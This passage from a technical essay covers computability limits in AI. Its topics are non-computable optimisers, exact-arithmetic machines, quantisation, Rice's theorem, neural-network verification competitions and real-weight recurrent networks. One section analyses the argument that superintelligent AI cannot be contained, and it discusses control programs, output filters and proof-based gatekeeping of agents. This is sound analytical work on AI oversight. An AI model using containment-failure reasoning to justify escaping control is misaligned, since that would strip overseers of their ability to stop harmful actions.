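The theorem measures the distance between weights, but networks with very different weights can compute almost the same function. For example, a network that always outputs 0 reproduces the millionth-high spike with an error of at most a millionth. Boche and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always find a network whose outputs match the training data to within any chosen ε, provided that some network with the given architecture produced the data. The algorithm lists all networks with fractional weights and tests them in turn until one fits. They describe the algorithm as a theoretical device that is rarely usable in practice, and note that a stored table of the training data would fit just as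 well.

A guarantee for new inputs requires a limit on the weights. If no weight in the spike example may exceed 10, no slope exceeds 300. If the search considers only such networks and fits the samples to within 0.005, an error below 0.01 at every input requires each input to lie within about 0.000008 of a sample. This takes about 60,000 evenly spaced samples, and the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

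### Optimisation problems with no computable minimiser

Training usually means minimising an error, and *Computability of Optimizers* gives a general condition under which no program can find a minimiser or maximiser. Suppose a program can vary the parameters of a problem continuously, and at some point the solution jumps by at least κ. Under mild further conditions, no program can then guarantee an error below κ/2. The paper applies this to six kinds of task:

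- finding the weights that minimise the training error of a small neural network
- choosing the portfolio of shares with the highest expected logarithmic growth
- choosing how often to send each symbol through a noisy channel in order to transmit as much information as possible
- finding the function that best separates two probability distributions, a task that occurs in training some image generators
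- finding the shortest independent vectors in a lattice, which is a regular grid of points
- solving linear programs with real coefficients

In a simple case of the portfolio problem, there are two shares, and the second always returns α times as much as the first. If α is below 1, it is best to put all the money in the first share, and if α is above 1, in the second. At α = 1, every split is equally good. In 1984, Thomas Cover published an algorithm that improves a portfolio step by step and converges to an optimal one, but no program can always determine when the portfolio is close enough.

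As with lasso, the loss from choosing wrongly near the jump is small. If α is 1.0001, an investor who picks the wrong share ends up with about 0.01% less money. *Computability of Optimizers* points out that in some of these problems the best achievable value is computable even though the solution is not.

The paper also gives a minimum error for each task, but two of these figures are larger than its examples support. The two sets of weights for the neural network differ by 6 in total, not 8, once their rows are matched in the best order, so the minimum error is 3 instead of 4. The two solutions for the channel differ by 1 in total, so the minimum error is 1/2 instead of 1.

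### What exact real arithmetic would change

A BSS machine can apply the braking rule to every pair of real numbers, because it can calculate v² − 16d and compare the result with 0. It can likewise apply any classifier whose classes are semialgebraic sets to every real input. It can also pick the class with the highest score in a network built from max(0, x), even when two scores are equal.

Even a BSS machine cannot decide some classes, such as the Mandelbrot set. This is the set of complex numbers c for which the sequence 0, c, c² + c, ..., in which each term is the square of the previous one plus c, stays bounded. Every set that a BSS machine can decide is a countable union of semialgebraic sets, and the Mandelbrot set is not such a union. A BSS machine can still confirm that c lies outside the set, because the sequence then eventually reaches a number with absolute value above 2.

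A BSS machine cannot decide the Mandelbrot set, because the set is not a countable union of semialgebraic pieces. If it were, every boundary point would lie on the edge of some piece, since the set contains its own boundary and no boundary point can lie in the interior of a piece. Each edge consists of points and smooth curves, so a countable collection of edges has dimension at most 1. But Mitsuhiro Shishikura proved in the 1990s that the boundary has Hausdorff dimension 2, a measure of dimension that also applies to fractals. Peter Hertling has shown that a Turing machine can draw the set to any accuracy if a well-known conjecture about its structure is true.

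Exact arithmetic would also help with training in some cases. Given eight exact samples of the spike, two on each of its four straight pieces, an exact machine can calculate the slopes and the points where they change. A Turing machine can do this too if the slopes are guaranteed to differ. But a program that must handle every set of samples also has to test whether neighbouring slopes are equal, as they are for a network that always outputs 0, and only the exact machine can do that. Neither machine can find the spike if all the samples miss it.

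For a real car, v and d come from sensors, so the objection about measured inputs applies to the braking rule as well.

### Classifiers and training on a grid

Digital computers normally quantise real numbers, which means replacing them with values from a limited set. In fixed-point quantisation, every number is a whole multiple of some small unit, so a program can treat all numbers as whole numbers and test exactly whether two of them are equal.

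If the car records its speed as V tenths of a metre per second and the distance as D centimetres, the rule v² ≥ 16d becomes V² ≥ 16D. For V = 200 and D = 2,500, both sides are 40,000, and any computer can confirm that they are equal.

Boche and colleagues prove that every classifier on a bounded grid is computable, because a program can contain a table with the correct class for each input. The proof shows only that such a program exists. Even for small grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 levels of brightness, the table would need about 10^1888 entries, so nobody could write it out even if they knew every correct class. On an unbounded grid, some classifiers remain non-computable, such as one that takes numbers encoding programs and classifies each program as "halts" or "never halts".

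Training also becomes easier. If the weights and data are whole numbers, a program can test one network after another until it finds one that matches the training data exactly. Boche and colleagues also prove that for every network there is a set of samples from which an algorithm can recover the whole function. But in their proof, one sample's input encodes the network's weights, and the algorithm decodes it. The result contradicts the corresponding impossibility statement for real numbers, but it does not show that an algorithm can learn the function from ordinary examples.

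### Deployed models

Deployed neural networks use quantised numbers, often with very low precision. According to the model card for OpenAI's gpt-oss language models, released in August 2025, most of their weights are in a format called MXFP4, which uses about 4.25 bits per weight. In this format, 32 weights share a scale factor, and each weight is that factor multiplied by one of 15 values from −6 to 6.

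The inputs are finite too. An image file has finitely many pixels, each with finitely many possible brightness levels, and a language model reads a limited number of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. With fixed settings and a fixed order of operations, such a model's output is therefore a computable function of its input. No theorem about real-number inputs prevents a digital computer from running the model exactly as specified.

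The order of operations matters because of rounding. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the last digits. Two computers can therefore get different results from the same model. Engineers can prevent this without exact real numbers by fixing the order.

### Whether the grid matches the task

Quantisation replaces the original task with a similar one, and a program can solve the new task perfectly and still give wrong answers to the original. Suppose the car's true speed is 20.04 metres per second and the obstacle is 25.05 metres away. Then v² is about 401.6, which is more than 16d, or 400.8, so the car should brake. If the car rounds its speed to 20.0, v² becomes 400, which is less than 400.8, and the program lets the car continue.

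Boche and colleagues argue that checking whether a quantised problem matches the original is itself non-computable. They take a function f that no Turing machine can compute, and compare f(x) with the value of f at the whole number nearest to x. They state that, for small enough ε, no algorithm can always determine whether the two values differ by less than ε. They repeat this statement in their paper on the AI Act and conclude that no algorithm can guarantee that a quantised problem faithfully represents the original.

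The proposition is false if f rounds x to the nearest whole number. This f is not computable, but the two values are always equal, so the correct answer is always yes. When f changes under rounding, the proposition holds even for f(x) = x because, as with the exit flag, the answer switches at an exact threshold. Rounding to a whole number never changes x by more than 1/2, so an engineer can still guarantee a limit on the error.

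At speeds around 20 metres per second, rounding the speed and distance changes v² − 16d in the braking rule by less than 2.1. A program that brakes whenever the rounded values give v² + 2.1 ≥ 16d is therefore guaranteed to brake whenever the car should, although it will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

This guarantee depends on having a formula for the boundary. Without one, as in pedestrian recognition, an engineer cannot calculate how much difference rounding the pixels might make. An exact machine would not help, because it would need the formula too.

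## Proving what a program will never do

Some guarantees cover everything a program might ever do, such as a guarantee that an AI agent will never delete a user's files, whatever it reads and however long it runs. The objection about measured inputs does not apply to checking these guarantees, because the input is the program's text, which a computer can read exactly. No Turing machine can decide all of them, and an exact machine can do so only if its program contains a very unusual constant.

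### Why testing cannot confirm "never"

A single observation can refute the claim that a program never does something, but running the program cannot confirm the claim, however long it runs. Suppose a program checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and prints a message if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the program never prints anything. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi reported in 2014 that they had checked the conjecture up to 4 × 10^18, but a larger even number could still be a counterexample, and only a proof could rule that out.

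A machine can confirm that a program does X on some input, as long as X is recognisable when it happens. It runs the program for one step on the first input, then for two steps on each of the first two inputs, and so on until X occurs. Doing X is therefore semidecidable. Never doing X is not, because if another search could confirm every true "never" claim, a machine could run both searches side by side and always get an answer. With "halts" as X, this would solve the halting problem.

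In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that a similar limit applies to nearly every question about a program's behaviour. If a property depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and some programs have it while others don't, no Turing machine can decide for every program whether it has that property. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contrasts these properties with structural ones, such as having at most 100 internal states, which a machine can check by reading the program's description.

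The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a program C could decide the property. We can assume that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, because otherwise we could use the opposite property. Let G be a program that has the property. For any program P, write a program Q that runs P, ignores the result, and then runs G. If P halts, Q behaves like G and has the property. If P never halts, Q never outputs anything and lacks it. Running C on Q would therefore show whether P halts.

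### The argument that AI cannot be contained

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. They call such an AI containable if a control program can stop it whenever its program would harm people and let it run otherwise. They assume the AI can run any program a Turing machine can.

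For any program T and input I, one can write a second program that runs T on I in isolation and then harms people. This second program causes harm exactly when T halts on I, so a control program that always predicted harm correctly would solve the halting problem.

The proof rules out a control program that judges every program in advance without ever blocking a harmless one. It still allows one that also blocks doubtful cases, just as the theorem about exit flags allowed a flag that sometimes raises a false alarm.

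A control program could also run the AI's program one step at a time and stop it just before it harms people, without determining whether T halts. This is possible because the proof treats harming people as a single explicit operation. Real harmful actions are much harder to recognise, but that difficulty does not come from the halting problem.

Alfonseca and colleagues also consider formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification. They reject it because it works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligence would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input.

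### Programs designed to be provable

The standard reply is that Rice's theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but does not prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. Such a proof may be possible even if the program is written in a general-purpose language and accepts unlimited input.

Suppose a thermostat program starts with a target of 20 degrees. Every minute it reads a request to raise or lower the target by 1 degree, and carries it out unless the new target would be above 25 or below 15. The program runs forever and can receive infinitely many different sequences of requests. But the target starts between 15 and 25, and no step can take it out of this range, so it never exceeds 25. This proof uses an invariant, which is a condition that every step preserves.

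Finding invariants and detailed proofs for large programs takes a lot of work. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) argues that language models are well suited to proposing them. Nobody has to trust the model, because a proof checker rejects any proof that is wrong.

People can also prove whether some programs halt, even when nobody designed those programs to be provable. To illustrate how hard it is to predict programs, Alfonseca and colleagues used about 40 Turing machines, each with five working states, that nobody had proved to run forever. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge determined which five-state machines halt when started on a blank tape, and a computer checked the proof.

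No fixed set of rules can certify every safe program without also certifying some unsafe ones. If one could, an ordinary computer could confirm every true "never" claim by applying the rules in every possible way until it found a certificate, but no ordinary computer can confirm all such claims. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a limit of this kind as a theorem about gatekeeping AI agents. A developer can still run only programs that come with a proof, but will then reject some safe ones.

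Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, represent human values by a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output an AI gives for an input. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every AI whether the judge would accept all its outputs. Melo and colleagues therefore propose building AI systems from components with proven properties and ensuring that the systems always halt.

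A neural network with a fixed number of layers always halts. A language model that writes until it produces an end marker might not, so developers limit the length of its output. An agent that calls the model in a loop needs its own limit. A filter can run the judge on each finished output and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. Every output then satisfies the judge, although Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.

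The title of the 2025 journal version, *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, claims too much. Suppose a program takes a whole number n, runs some other program P for n steps, and outputs "harm" if P has halted by then. This program always halts, but determining whether it ever outputs "harm" means determining whether P halts, which no algorithm can do for every P. The question becomes decidable if the length of the input is also limited, as in the neural network example that Melo and colleagues give. A checker can then try every input, but there are about 10^301 possible inputs of 1,000 bits. Melo and colleagues also point out that decidability does not make a system aligned.

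### What an exact machine adds

A BSS machine whose program contains only fractions as constants cannot decide anything about digital programs that a Turing machine cannot. The text of a digital program can be written as a whole number, and adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing whole numbers and fractions always gives another fraction. A Turing machine can therefore carry out the same steps and comparisons exactly.

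Adding π as a constant does not help. Every number in the machine's memory is then a ratio of polynomials in π with rational coefficients, which a Turing machine can store. Since π is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with rational coefficients, the number is 0 only if every coefficient in the numerator is 0. Otherwise, the Turing machine can find the number's sign by approximating π closely enough. A longer version of this argument covers any finite list of computable constants, so an exact machine needs an uncomputable constant to gain any advantage over a Turing machine here.

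One such constant is the number s described earlier, whose nth binary digit is 1 if the nth program halts and 0 otherwise. The machine reads one digit at a time by doubling and comparing with 1. If s began with the same digits as 0.7, which is 0.1011… in binary, the first four steps would be approximately:

| Program | After doubling | At least 1? | Answer | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | Yes | Halts | 0.4 |
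| 2 | 0.8 | No | Never halts | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1.6 | Yes | Halts | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | Yes | Halts | 0.2 |

To check that an agent never deletes files, a programmer would write a second program that searches all the agent's possible runs and halts if it finds a deletion. If the digit for this second program is 0, the agent never deletes a file.

Some questions need a different constant. A machine can use s to determine whether a program eventually answers a given request, but confirming this way that the program answers every request would take infinitely many checks. Another constant could store, for each program, whether it answers every request.

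It is unclear where anyone would get such a constant. A computer can run all programs side by side, recording a 0 for each and changing it to 1 if the program halts. The fractions with these digits rise towards s, but nobody can calculate how close they are, because any remaining 0 might still change. No program can calculate all the digits of s, so someone would have to find s in nature and build it into the machine. They would have no general way to check that its zeros were correct.

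Reading the digits would also take too long. There are about 10^30 programs of up to 100 bits, so some of their answers are about 10^30 digits into s. At a billion doublings per second, reaching them would take more than 30 trillion years.

A programmer could instead store how many programs of up to 100 bits halt, a number with only about 100 binary digits. Even a digital computer could then run all these programs until that many had halted and conclude that the rest never will. But no program can calculate, for every maximum program length, an upper limit on how long this would take.

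### The exact machine's own halting problem

Even with s in its program, an exact machine cannot decide the halting problem for exact machines. One can encode an exact machine's flow chart as whole numbers and list its constants after them, so another exact machine can read the complete program.

The diagonal argument for Turing machines therefore applies here too. If an exact machine H decided this problem, a machine D could apply H to D's own description and then do the opposite of what H predicted. So H cannot exist, whatever constants it contains, because D can contain the same ones.

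A simple example is a machine that takes a real number x and tries fractions one by one until one equals x. It halts exactly when x is rational. *An Explicit Solution to Post's Problem over the Reals* shows that no BSS machine can decide whether x is rational, and that this problem is strictly easier than the BSS halting problem.

The first part follows from the theorem that the inputs on which a BSS machine halts form a countable union of semialgebraic sets. If a machine could decide whether x is rational, another could halt exactly on the irrational numbers, so the irrational numbers would be a union of countably many points and intervals. But every interval contains rational numbers, so the union could include only points, and countably many points cannot cover the irrational numbers.

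Calvert, Kramer and Miller (2011) proved in *Noncomputable functions in the Blum-Shub-Smale model* that an oracle that recognises the members of a countable set of real numbers would not solve the BSS halting problem either. This applies, for example, to an oracle for the numbers that encode the digital programs that halt.

An exact machine with s in its program could therefore check any digital AI system for a recognisable kind of forbidden behaviour. But if developers ran AI systems on exact machines, no exact machine could check all of them. A more powerful kind of machine might be able to, but if it could also run programs like D, it would have an undecidable halting problem too. Proofs about particular programs would still be possible, and the proof about the thermostat works for both digital and exact machines.

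### Verifying neural networks

The halting problem does not arise for a single pass through a neural network, because the number of steps is fixed. Neural-network verification means determining whether any input in a given region produces a forbidden output. For networks built from ReLU units, which calculate max(0, x), a digital computer can always decide this if the weights and the limits of the region are fractions.

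For example, suppose a network calculates

y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂ − x₁)

and we want to prove that y is never above 1 when x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1. Each term is at most 1, which only shows that y is at most 2. We can get a better bound by splitting the problem into two cases. If x₁ is at least x₂, the second term is 0 and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. The other case is the same with x₁ and x₂ exchanged, so the claim is true.

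Each unit generally either outputs 0 or passes its input on. Once a verifier assumes one or the other for every unit, the network is linear, and the verifier can check that case by linear programming. A network with 300 units has up to 2^300, or about 10^90, cases. Practical verifiers first calculate rough bounds and split a case only if the bounds do not settle it.

*DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) cites proofs that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so a counterexample is easy to check once found. But a fast method for verifying every network would also give a fast method for thousands of other hard problems, including 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c".

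ReLU units can represent the conditions in a 3-SAT problem, such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the unit max(0, 1 − a − b − (1 − c)) outputs 1 when this condition fails and 0 when it holds. Further units can exclude values between 0 and 1. Deciding whether the network can output 0 for every condition at once then solves the 3-SAT problem.

In practice, verifiers can often handle networks of moderate size. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools, up from the seven ranked in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). The tool α,β-CROWN won both competitions. In the main track of 2026, it answered 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving 1,982 claims and refuting 1,182. The runner-up,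 which its developers wrote in two months using the AI programming tool Claude Code, answered 3,108.

The winner's results on five of the test sets were:

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aircraft collisions (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Keeping a controlled system safe (cersyve) | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Generating road images (cGAN) | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |
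| Classifying small images (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |

The aircraft networks have 300 units each. When researchers first verified them, questions took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question. The road-image results show that a large network can be feasible to verify if only a few inputs vary. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, far fewer than the billions in large language models.

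Most of the image questions concern whether small changes to one particular picture can change its classification, so a proof covers only that picture and small changes to it. The cersyve questions are closer to the thermostat guarantee. They concern whether a condition on the state of a system controlled by a neural network is an invariant throughout a bounded region.

Verification can still fail on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe tests of verification tools on six image classifiers, with 10,000 questions per classifier. The winning tool failed to answer about 5% of the questions within the limit of 1,000 seconds per question. One classifier was right on 83.5% of the test images, but the tool could guarantee the right answer under small changes in brightness for only 66%.

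Verifiers can also make mistakes. The competition recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 94 for the tool in fourth place. The organisers hope to eventually require proofs that another program can check.

Many verification methods treat the network as a function of exact real numbers, but the computer that runs it rounds each result, so a counterexample very close to the limit may count as valid on one computer and invalid on another. An exact machine would avoid this mismatch, but engineers can also leave a safety margin or verify the rounded calculation itself. According to Isac and colleagues, verifying quantised networks can be even harder than verifying ideal ones, although it remains decidable because there are only finitely many inputs.

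### Sigmoid networks and Tarski's problem

Nobody knows whether verification is decidable for some other networks, such as those that use the sigmoid function, e^x/(e^x + 1), a common alternative to ReLU. Tarski's algorithm decides statements about polynomials, but it does not cover e^x. Whether any algorithm can decide such statements when they also contain e^x has been an open problem since the 1950s.

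Isac and colleagues prove that an algorithm for Tarski's problem exists if and only if an algorithm exists that can verify all neural networks that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh, and NLReLU. NLReLU is the function ln(max(0, x) + 1).

In one direction, a verifier can replace y = sigmoid(x) with the equation (e^x + 1)y = e^x and pass the question to an algorithm for Tarski's problem. The other direction uses the activation functions to construct a logarithm. For x between 0 and 1,

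sigmoid⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x

Logarithms can then express multiplication, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. Reducing Tarski's problem to verification this way requires NLReLU, an activation function that engineers rarely use. Verification might therefore be decidable for networks with only the more common functions, even if Tarski's problem is not. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verifying sigmoid networks is decidable if Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement about the exponential function, is true.

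The difficulty disappears if a small error is acceptable. Suppose we want to prove that a network's output stays below 0.7 on a bounded region. If its highest value is 0.69 or 0.71, a digital computer can find the answer by approximating that value closely enough. If the highest value is exactly 0.7, no approximation is close enough, as in the test for zero. Exact arithmetic alone does not help here, because a BSS machine cannot compute e^x exactly. If the weights and limits are fractions, a BSS machine with computable constants can decide these questions for all sigmoid networks only if a Turing machine can.

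## Neural networks with real-valued weights

An exact machine can decide the halting problem only if its program contains an uncomputable constant. In the 1990s, Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag described neural networks whose connection weights could be such constants. The networks read and output ordinary bits, so the objection about measured inputs does not apply to them. They also never need to compare two numbers exactly. Any power they have beyond that of a Turing machine comes from their weights.

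### How the networks work

Each neuron's output is a number between 0 and 1. At every step, neuron i calculates a new output from the current outputs x_j and input bits u_j:

x_i ← σ(Σ a_ij x_j + Σ b_ij u_j + c_i)

The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and replaces negative numbers with 0 and numbers above 1 with 1. The weights a_ij, b_ij and c_i and the number of neurons stay fixed. The input arrives one bit at a time, and a second input line signals when it has ended.

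These networks are recurrent: they feed their outputs back into themselves, so they can run for any number of steps. Their computational power depends on their weights. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), networks with whole-number weights are essentially equivalent to finite automata. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states and no other memory. It can determine whether a string contains an even number of 1s, but not whether the string contains as many 1s as 0s, because it would have to remember a difference that can grow without limit.

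In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved that neural networks with rational weights can compute anything a Turing machine can.

### Storing a tape in two neurons

A Turing machine's tape can be split at the head into two stacks, which are lists that a machine can change only at the top. Moving the head takes a symbol off one stack and puts a symbol on the other. Siegelmann and Sontag store each stack as a single neuron's output, q.

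They write q in base 4, using the digit 1 for the bit 0 and the digit 3 for the bit 1. The bits 1, 0, 1 become 0.313, which is

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64

The network reads the top bit as σ(4q − 2). To remove it, the network calculates 4q − 2I − 1, where I is the bit it has just read. This shifts the remaining digits one place to the left:

| q | 4q − 2 | Top bit | New q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55/64 | 1.4375 | 1 | 7/16 |
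| 7/16 | −0.25 | 0 | 3/4 |
| 3/4 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To push a bit I onto the stack, the network computes q/4 + I/2 + 1/4. Pushing 1 onto the stack 7/16 gives 55/64 again.

The encoding works because it leaves gaps. A stack with 0 on top has q between 1/4 and 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has q between 3/4 and 1. The continuous function σ(4q − 2) rises from 0 to 1 in the gap between these ranges, so it reads the top bit without error. In ordinary binary notation, stacks starting with 0 and 1 can both have values arbitrarily close to 1/2, so reading the top bit would require an exact comparison.

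The network must also be able to leave a stack alone. It cannot multiply two outputs together, so Siegelmann and Sontag use a control signal c, which is 1 to remove the top bit and 0 to keep it:

σ(4q − 2I + 3c − 4) + σ(q − c)

If c is 1, the second term is 0 and the first is 4q − 2I − 1. If c is 0, the first term is 0 and the second is q.

Their universal network, which can run any program, has 1,058 neurons. Siegelmann (2003), in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing*, gives a later count of 886. No program can always determine whether a given neuron in such a network will ever output 0, because that program could be used to solve the halting problem.

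The proof assumes that a neuron can hold arbitrarily many digits and that the network can keep running after it has read its input. As *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out, engineers generally run recurrent networks for a number of steps proportional to the length of the input.

### What arbitrary real weights add

A language here is a set of bit strings. Deciding a language means determining whether any given string belongs to it, so every yes-or-no question about bit strings corresponds to a language.

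Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that the languages networks with real weights can decide in polynomial time are exactly those in P/poly. A language is in P/poly if a Turing machine can decide it in polynomial time with the help of an advice string. The advice need not be computable, but it can depend only on the input's length n, and its own length must be at most polynomial in n.

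For example, let a string of length n belong to the language if the nth program halts. One bit of advice per length is enough, so this language is in P/poly even though no Turing machine can decide it.

P/poly does not contain every language. There are about a million binary strings of length 20, and a language can include or exclude each one independently, but advice of n³ bits provides only 8,000 bits for all of them. The ordinary halting problem, in which the input is the program's text, is also outside P/poly. Any instance of a decidable problem can be rewritten as a slightly longer instance of the halting problem. If the halting problem were in P/poly, every decidable problem would be too, but some are not.

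With exponential time, a network can decide every language, because one weight can list the answers for all strings in order and the network can read through the list to the answer it needs. *Super-Turing Computation*, a page from Siegelmann's laboratory at UMass Amherst, correctly states that the model can solve the halting problem, but the network needs more than polynomial time for the ordinary halting problem.

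For P/poly, the proof uses an equivalent definition with one Boolean circuit for each input length. A Boolean circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. A single weight encodes all the circuits in base 9, using the digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. The digit 8 separates circuits, 6 starts a new layer and 0 starts a new gate. For example, a NOT gate attached to the second of three inputs is written 022242, where 22 means NOT and the 4 in 242 marks the second input. To process a string of length n, the network counts the 8s until it reaches the nth circuit, copies out its description and simulates the circuit. All the network's other weights are rational.

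Letting neurons multiply their inputs, or use one of many other activation functions, gives the networks at most a polynomial speedup. Siegelmann and Sontag therefore proposed that no reasonable analog computer can improve on their networks by more than a polynomial speedup. The networks probably cannot solve NP-complete problems such as 3-SAT in polynomial time. If they could, a long series of complexity classes that most researchers believe to be different would be the same.

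### How many digits of a weight the network uses

A run of T steps depends only on the first T digits of each weight, up to a constant factor. Removing a bit from a stack multiplies q, and any error in q, by 4. To read the 100th bit correctly, the network therefore needs the original q to within about 4^-100, or 10^-60.

The general proof uses the same idea. Suppose a neuron adds up at most L terms and no weight is larger than W. One step can multiply an existing error by at most LW, so after T steps an initial error has grown by a factor of at most (LW)^T. To keep the final error below 1/4, about T·log₂(LW) binary digits of each weight are enough. For 1,000 neurons and weights of up to about 10, this is about 13 binary digits per step.

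For inputs up to any given length, a network with suitably rounded weights gives the same answers as the original, and a digital computer can simulate the rounded network exactly. Infinite precision therefore matters only if one fixed network has to be right for inputs of every length.

A network needs at least one uncomputable weight to decide something no Turing machine can. A weight of π would not be enough, because π is computable. José Balcázar, Ricard Gavaldà and Siegelmann showed in 1997 that an infinite hierarchy of classes lies between the networks with rational weights and those with arbitrary real weights. The classes differ in how far the digits of the weights can be compressed into a short description that a program can expand quickly.

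### Davis's objection

The logician Martin Davis objected that the networks produce uncomputable answers only because someone has put those answers into the weights. In *Precision and Turing-computability*, a 2002 mailing-list message, he wrote that the weights are in effect inputs, and that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". He developed this criticism in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004).

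The proofs support Davis. The weight used to decide a language in exponential time lists the correct answers, and the one used for P/poly describes circuits that already solve the problem. *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) proves that the real weights correspond precisely to a Turing machine's advice. A Turing machine with the same advice is therefore as powerful as these networks, although the paper calls them "super-Turing".

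The theorems are nontrivial despite the objection. A weight can clearly store advice, but it is less obvious that a network running in polynomial time can never use more than a polynomial amount of it. Davis explicitly excluded such questions about limited time from his criticism.

Siegelmann replies that the constants of nature influence physical systems whether or not anyone can measure them. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, and their long-term behaviour depends on all the digits of those values. Siegelmann and Sontag had also suggested that finite precision might limit only the observer. Nobody would need to measure the weight, because the network itself turns the weight's digits into bits.

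This reply makes it conceivable that a physical system behaves uncomputably, but it does not explain how anyone could use the system to answer a chosen question. A weight with a random real value would be uncomputable with probability 1, and so would the sequence of bits that the network read from it. An endless series of coin tosses is also uncomputable with probability 1, but it does not help anyone decide which programs halt. The long-run argument is also weak for computation, because every answer arrives after finitely many steps and depends on finitely many digits.

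### Learning and randomness

A second reply is that brains learn, so their connections change. Jérémie Cabessa and Siegelmann proved in 2011 that a network whose weights change over time can decide the same languages as one with fixed real weights. This holds even if every weight is rational at every step, so no weight needs infinitely many digits.

However, the theorem allows the weights to change in any way. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) points out that the network receives these changes from outside, as a sequence of increasingly precise fractions, rather than calculating them or learning them from its surroundings. The sequence is another form of advice. If a program updated the weights by a fixed rule, using only the network's input and outputs, a Turing machine could carry out the same updates. Learning from examples could add uncomputable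 power only if the examples contained uncomputable information.

Randomness leads to a similar result. If some neurons behave like coins with arbitrary real probabilities, the network can decide the problems in a class called BPP/log* in polynomial time. These are roughly the problems that a randomised digital program can decide in polynomial time, with a small chance of error, if its advice grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input length.

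The advice is so short because the network has to estimate a probability by tossing the coin. To learn k binary digits, it needs about 4^k tosses, or about a million for 10 digits and a trillion for 20. With a polynomial number of tosses, it can learn only a logarithmic number of digits.

Fair coins would not provide any advice, because a Turing machine can list every possible sequence of tosses and calculate which answer is more likely. So the uncomputable information must again be present from the start, this time in a probability. The model requires less precision, since each toss gives a definite 0 or 1, but it still assumes that the probability stays constant to as many digits as the network needs.

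### Noise reduces the networks to finite automata

Siegelmann and Sontag describe their networks as mildly robust to noise. For any number of steps T, a small enough error does not affect the result. But the tolerable error shrinks exponentially as T grows, while the noise in a physical device does not shrink with longer runs.

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* (journal version 1998), Maass and Orponen kept the noise level fixed for inputs of any length. They proved that arbitrarily small noise reduces the networks to finite automata, even if the weights are exact, uncomputable real numbers and the networks have unlimited time.

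In the two-neuron tape, noise limits how many bits a neuron can store. The digits 1 and 3 in the fifth place of q differ by 2 × 4^-5, or about 0.00195. If noise can shift q by up to 0.001 in either direction, two stacks that differ only in the fifth bit can end up with the same value. The neuron can then reliably store only about four bits, instead of an unlimited number.

The theorem assumes that the number of neurons is fixed and that their outputs stay within a bounded range. It also assumes that after every step, noise moves the network to a random state, nearby or distant, and that the probability density of the new state has no arbitrarily sharp peaks. The network must be right with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, where ρ is above 0 and the same for every input. Its operations can be anything, including exact comparisons.

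If two input strings leave the network with almost the same probability distribution over its states, further steps cannot make the two distributions more different. So whatever bits follow, the chance of answering yes differs by less than 2ρ between the two cases, and the network must give the same answer in both. Because the noise smooths the distributions and the range is bounded, finitely many distributions can approximate all the possible ones. The input strings therefore fall into finitely many groups, and a finite automaton can keep track of which group the input is in.

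Conversely, for every language that a finite automaton can decide, some network decides it without errors, provided the noise can never shift an output by more than some small amount.

Maass and Orponen write that their framework also applies to the BSS machine "with some minor adjustments". One adjustment would have to be a limit on the size of the stored numbers. Suppose errors never exceed 0.1 but a machine can store numbers of any size. Starting from 1, it can double k times, rounding off the error each time, to get exactly 2^k. If it then multiplies 2^k by an exact constant s, it can read about k binary digits of s from the result despite the noise. But the stored number would have to double for each additional digit.

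### Gaussian noise and memory

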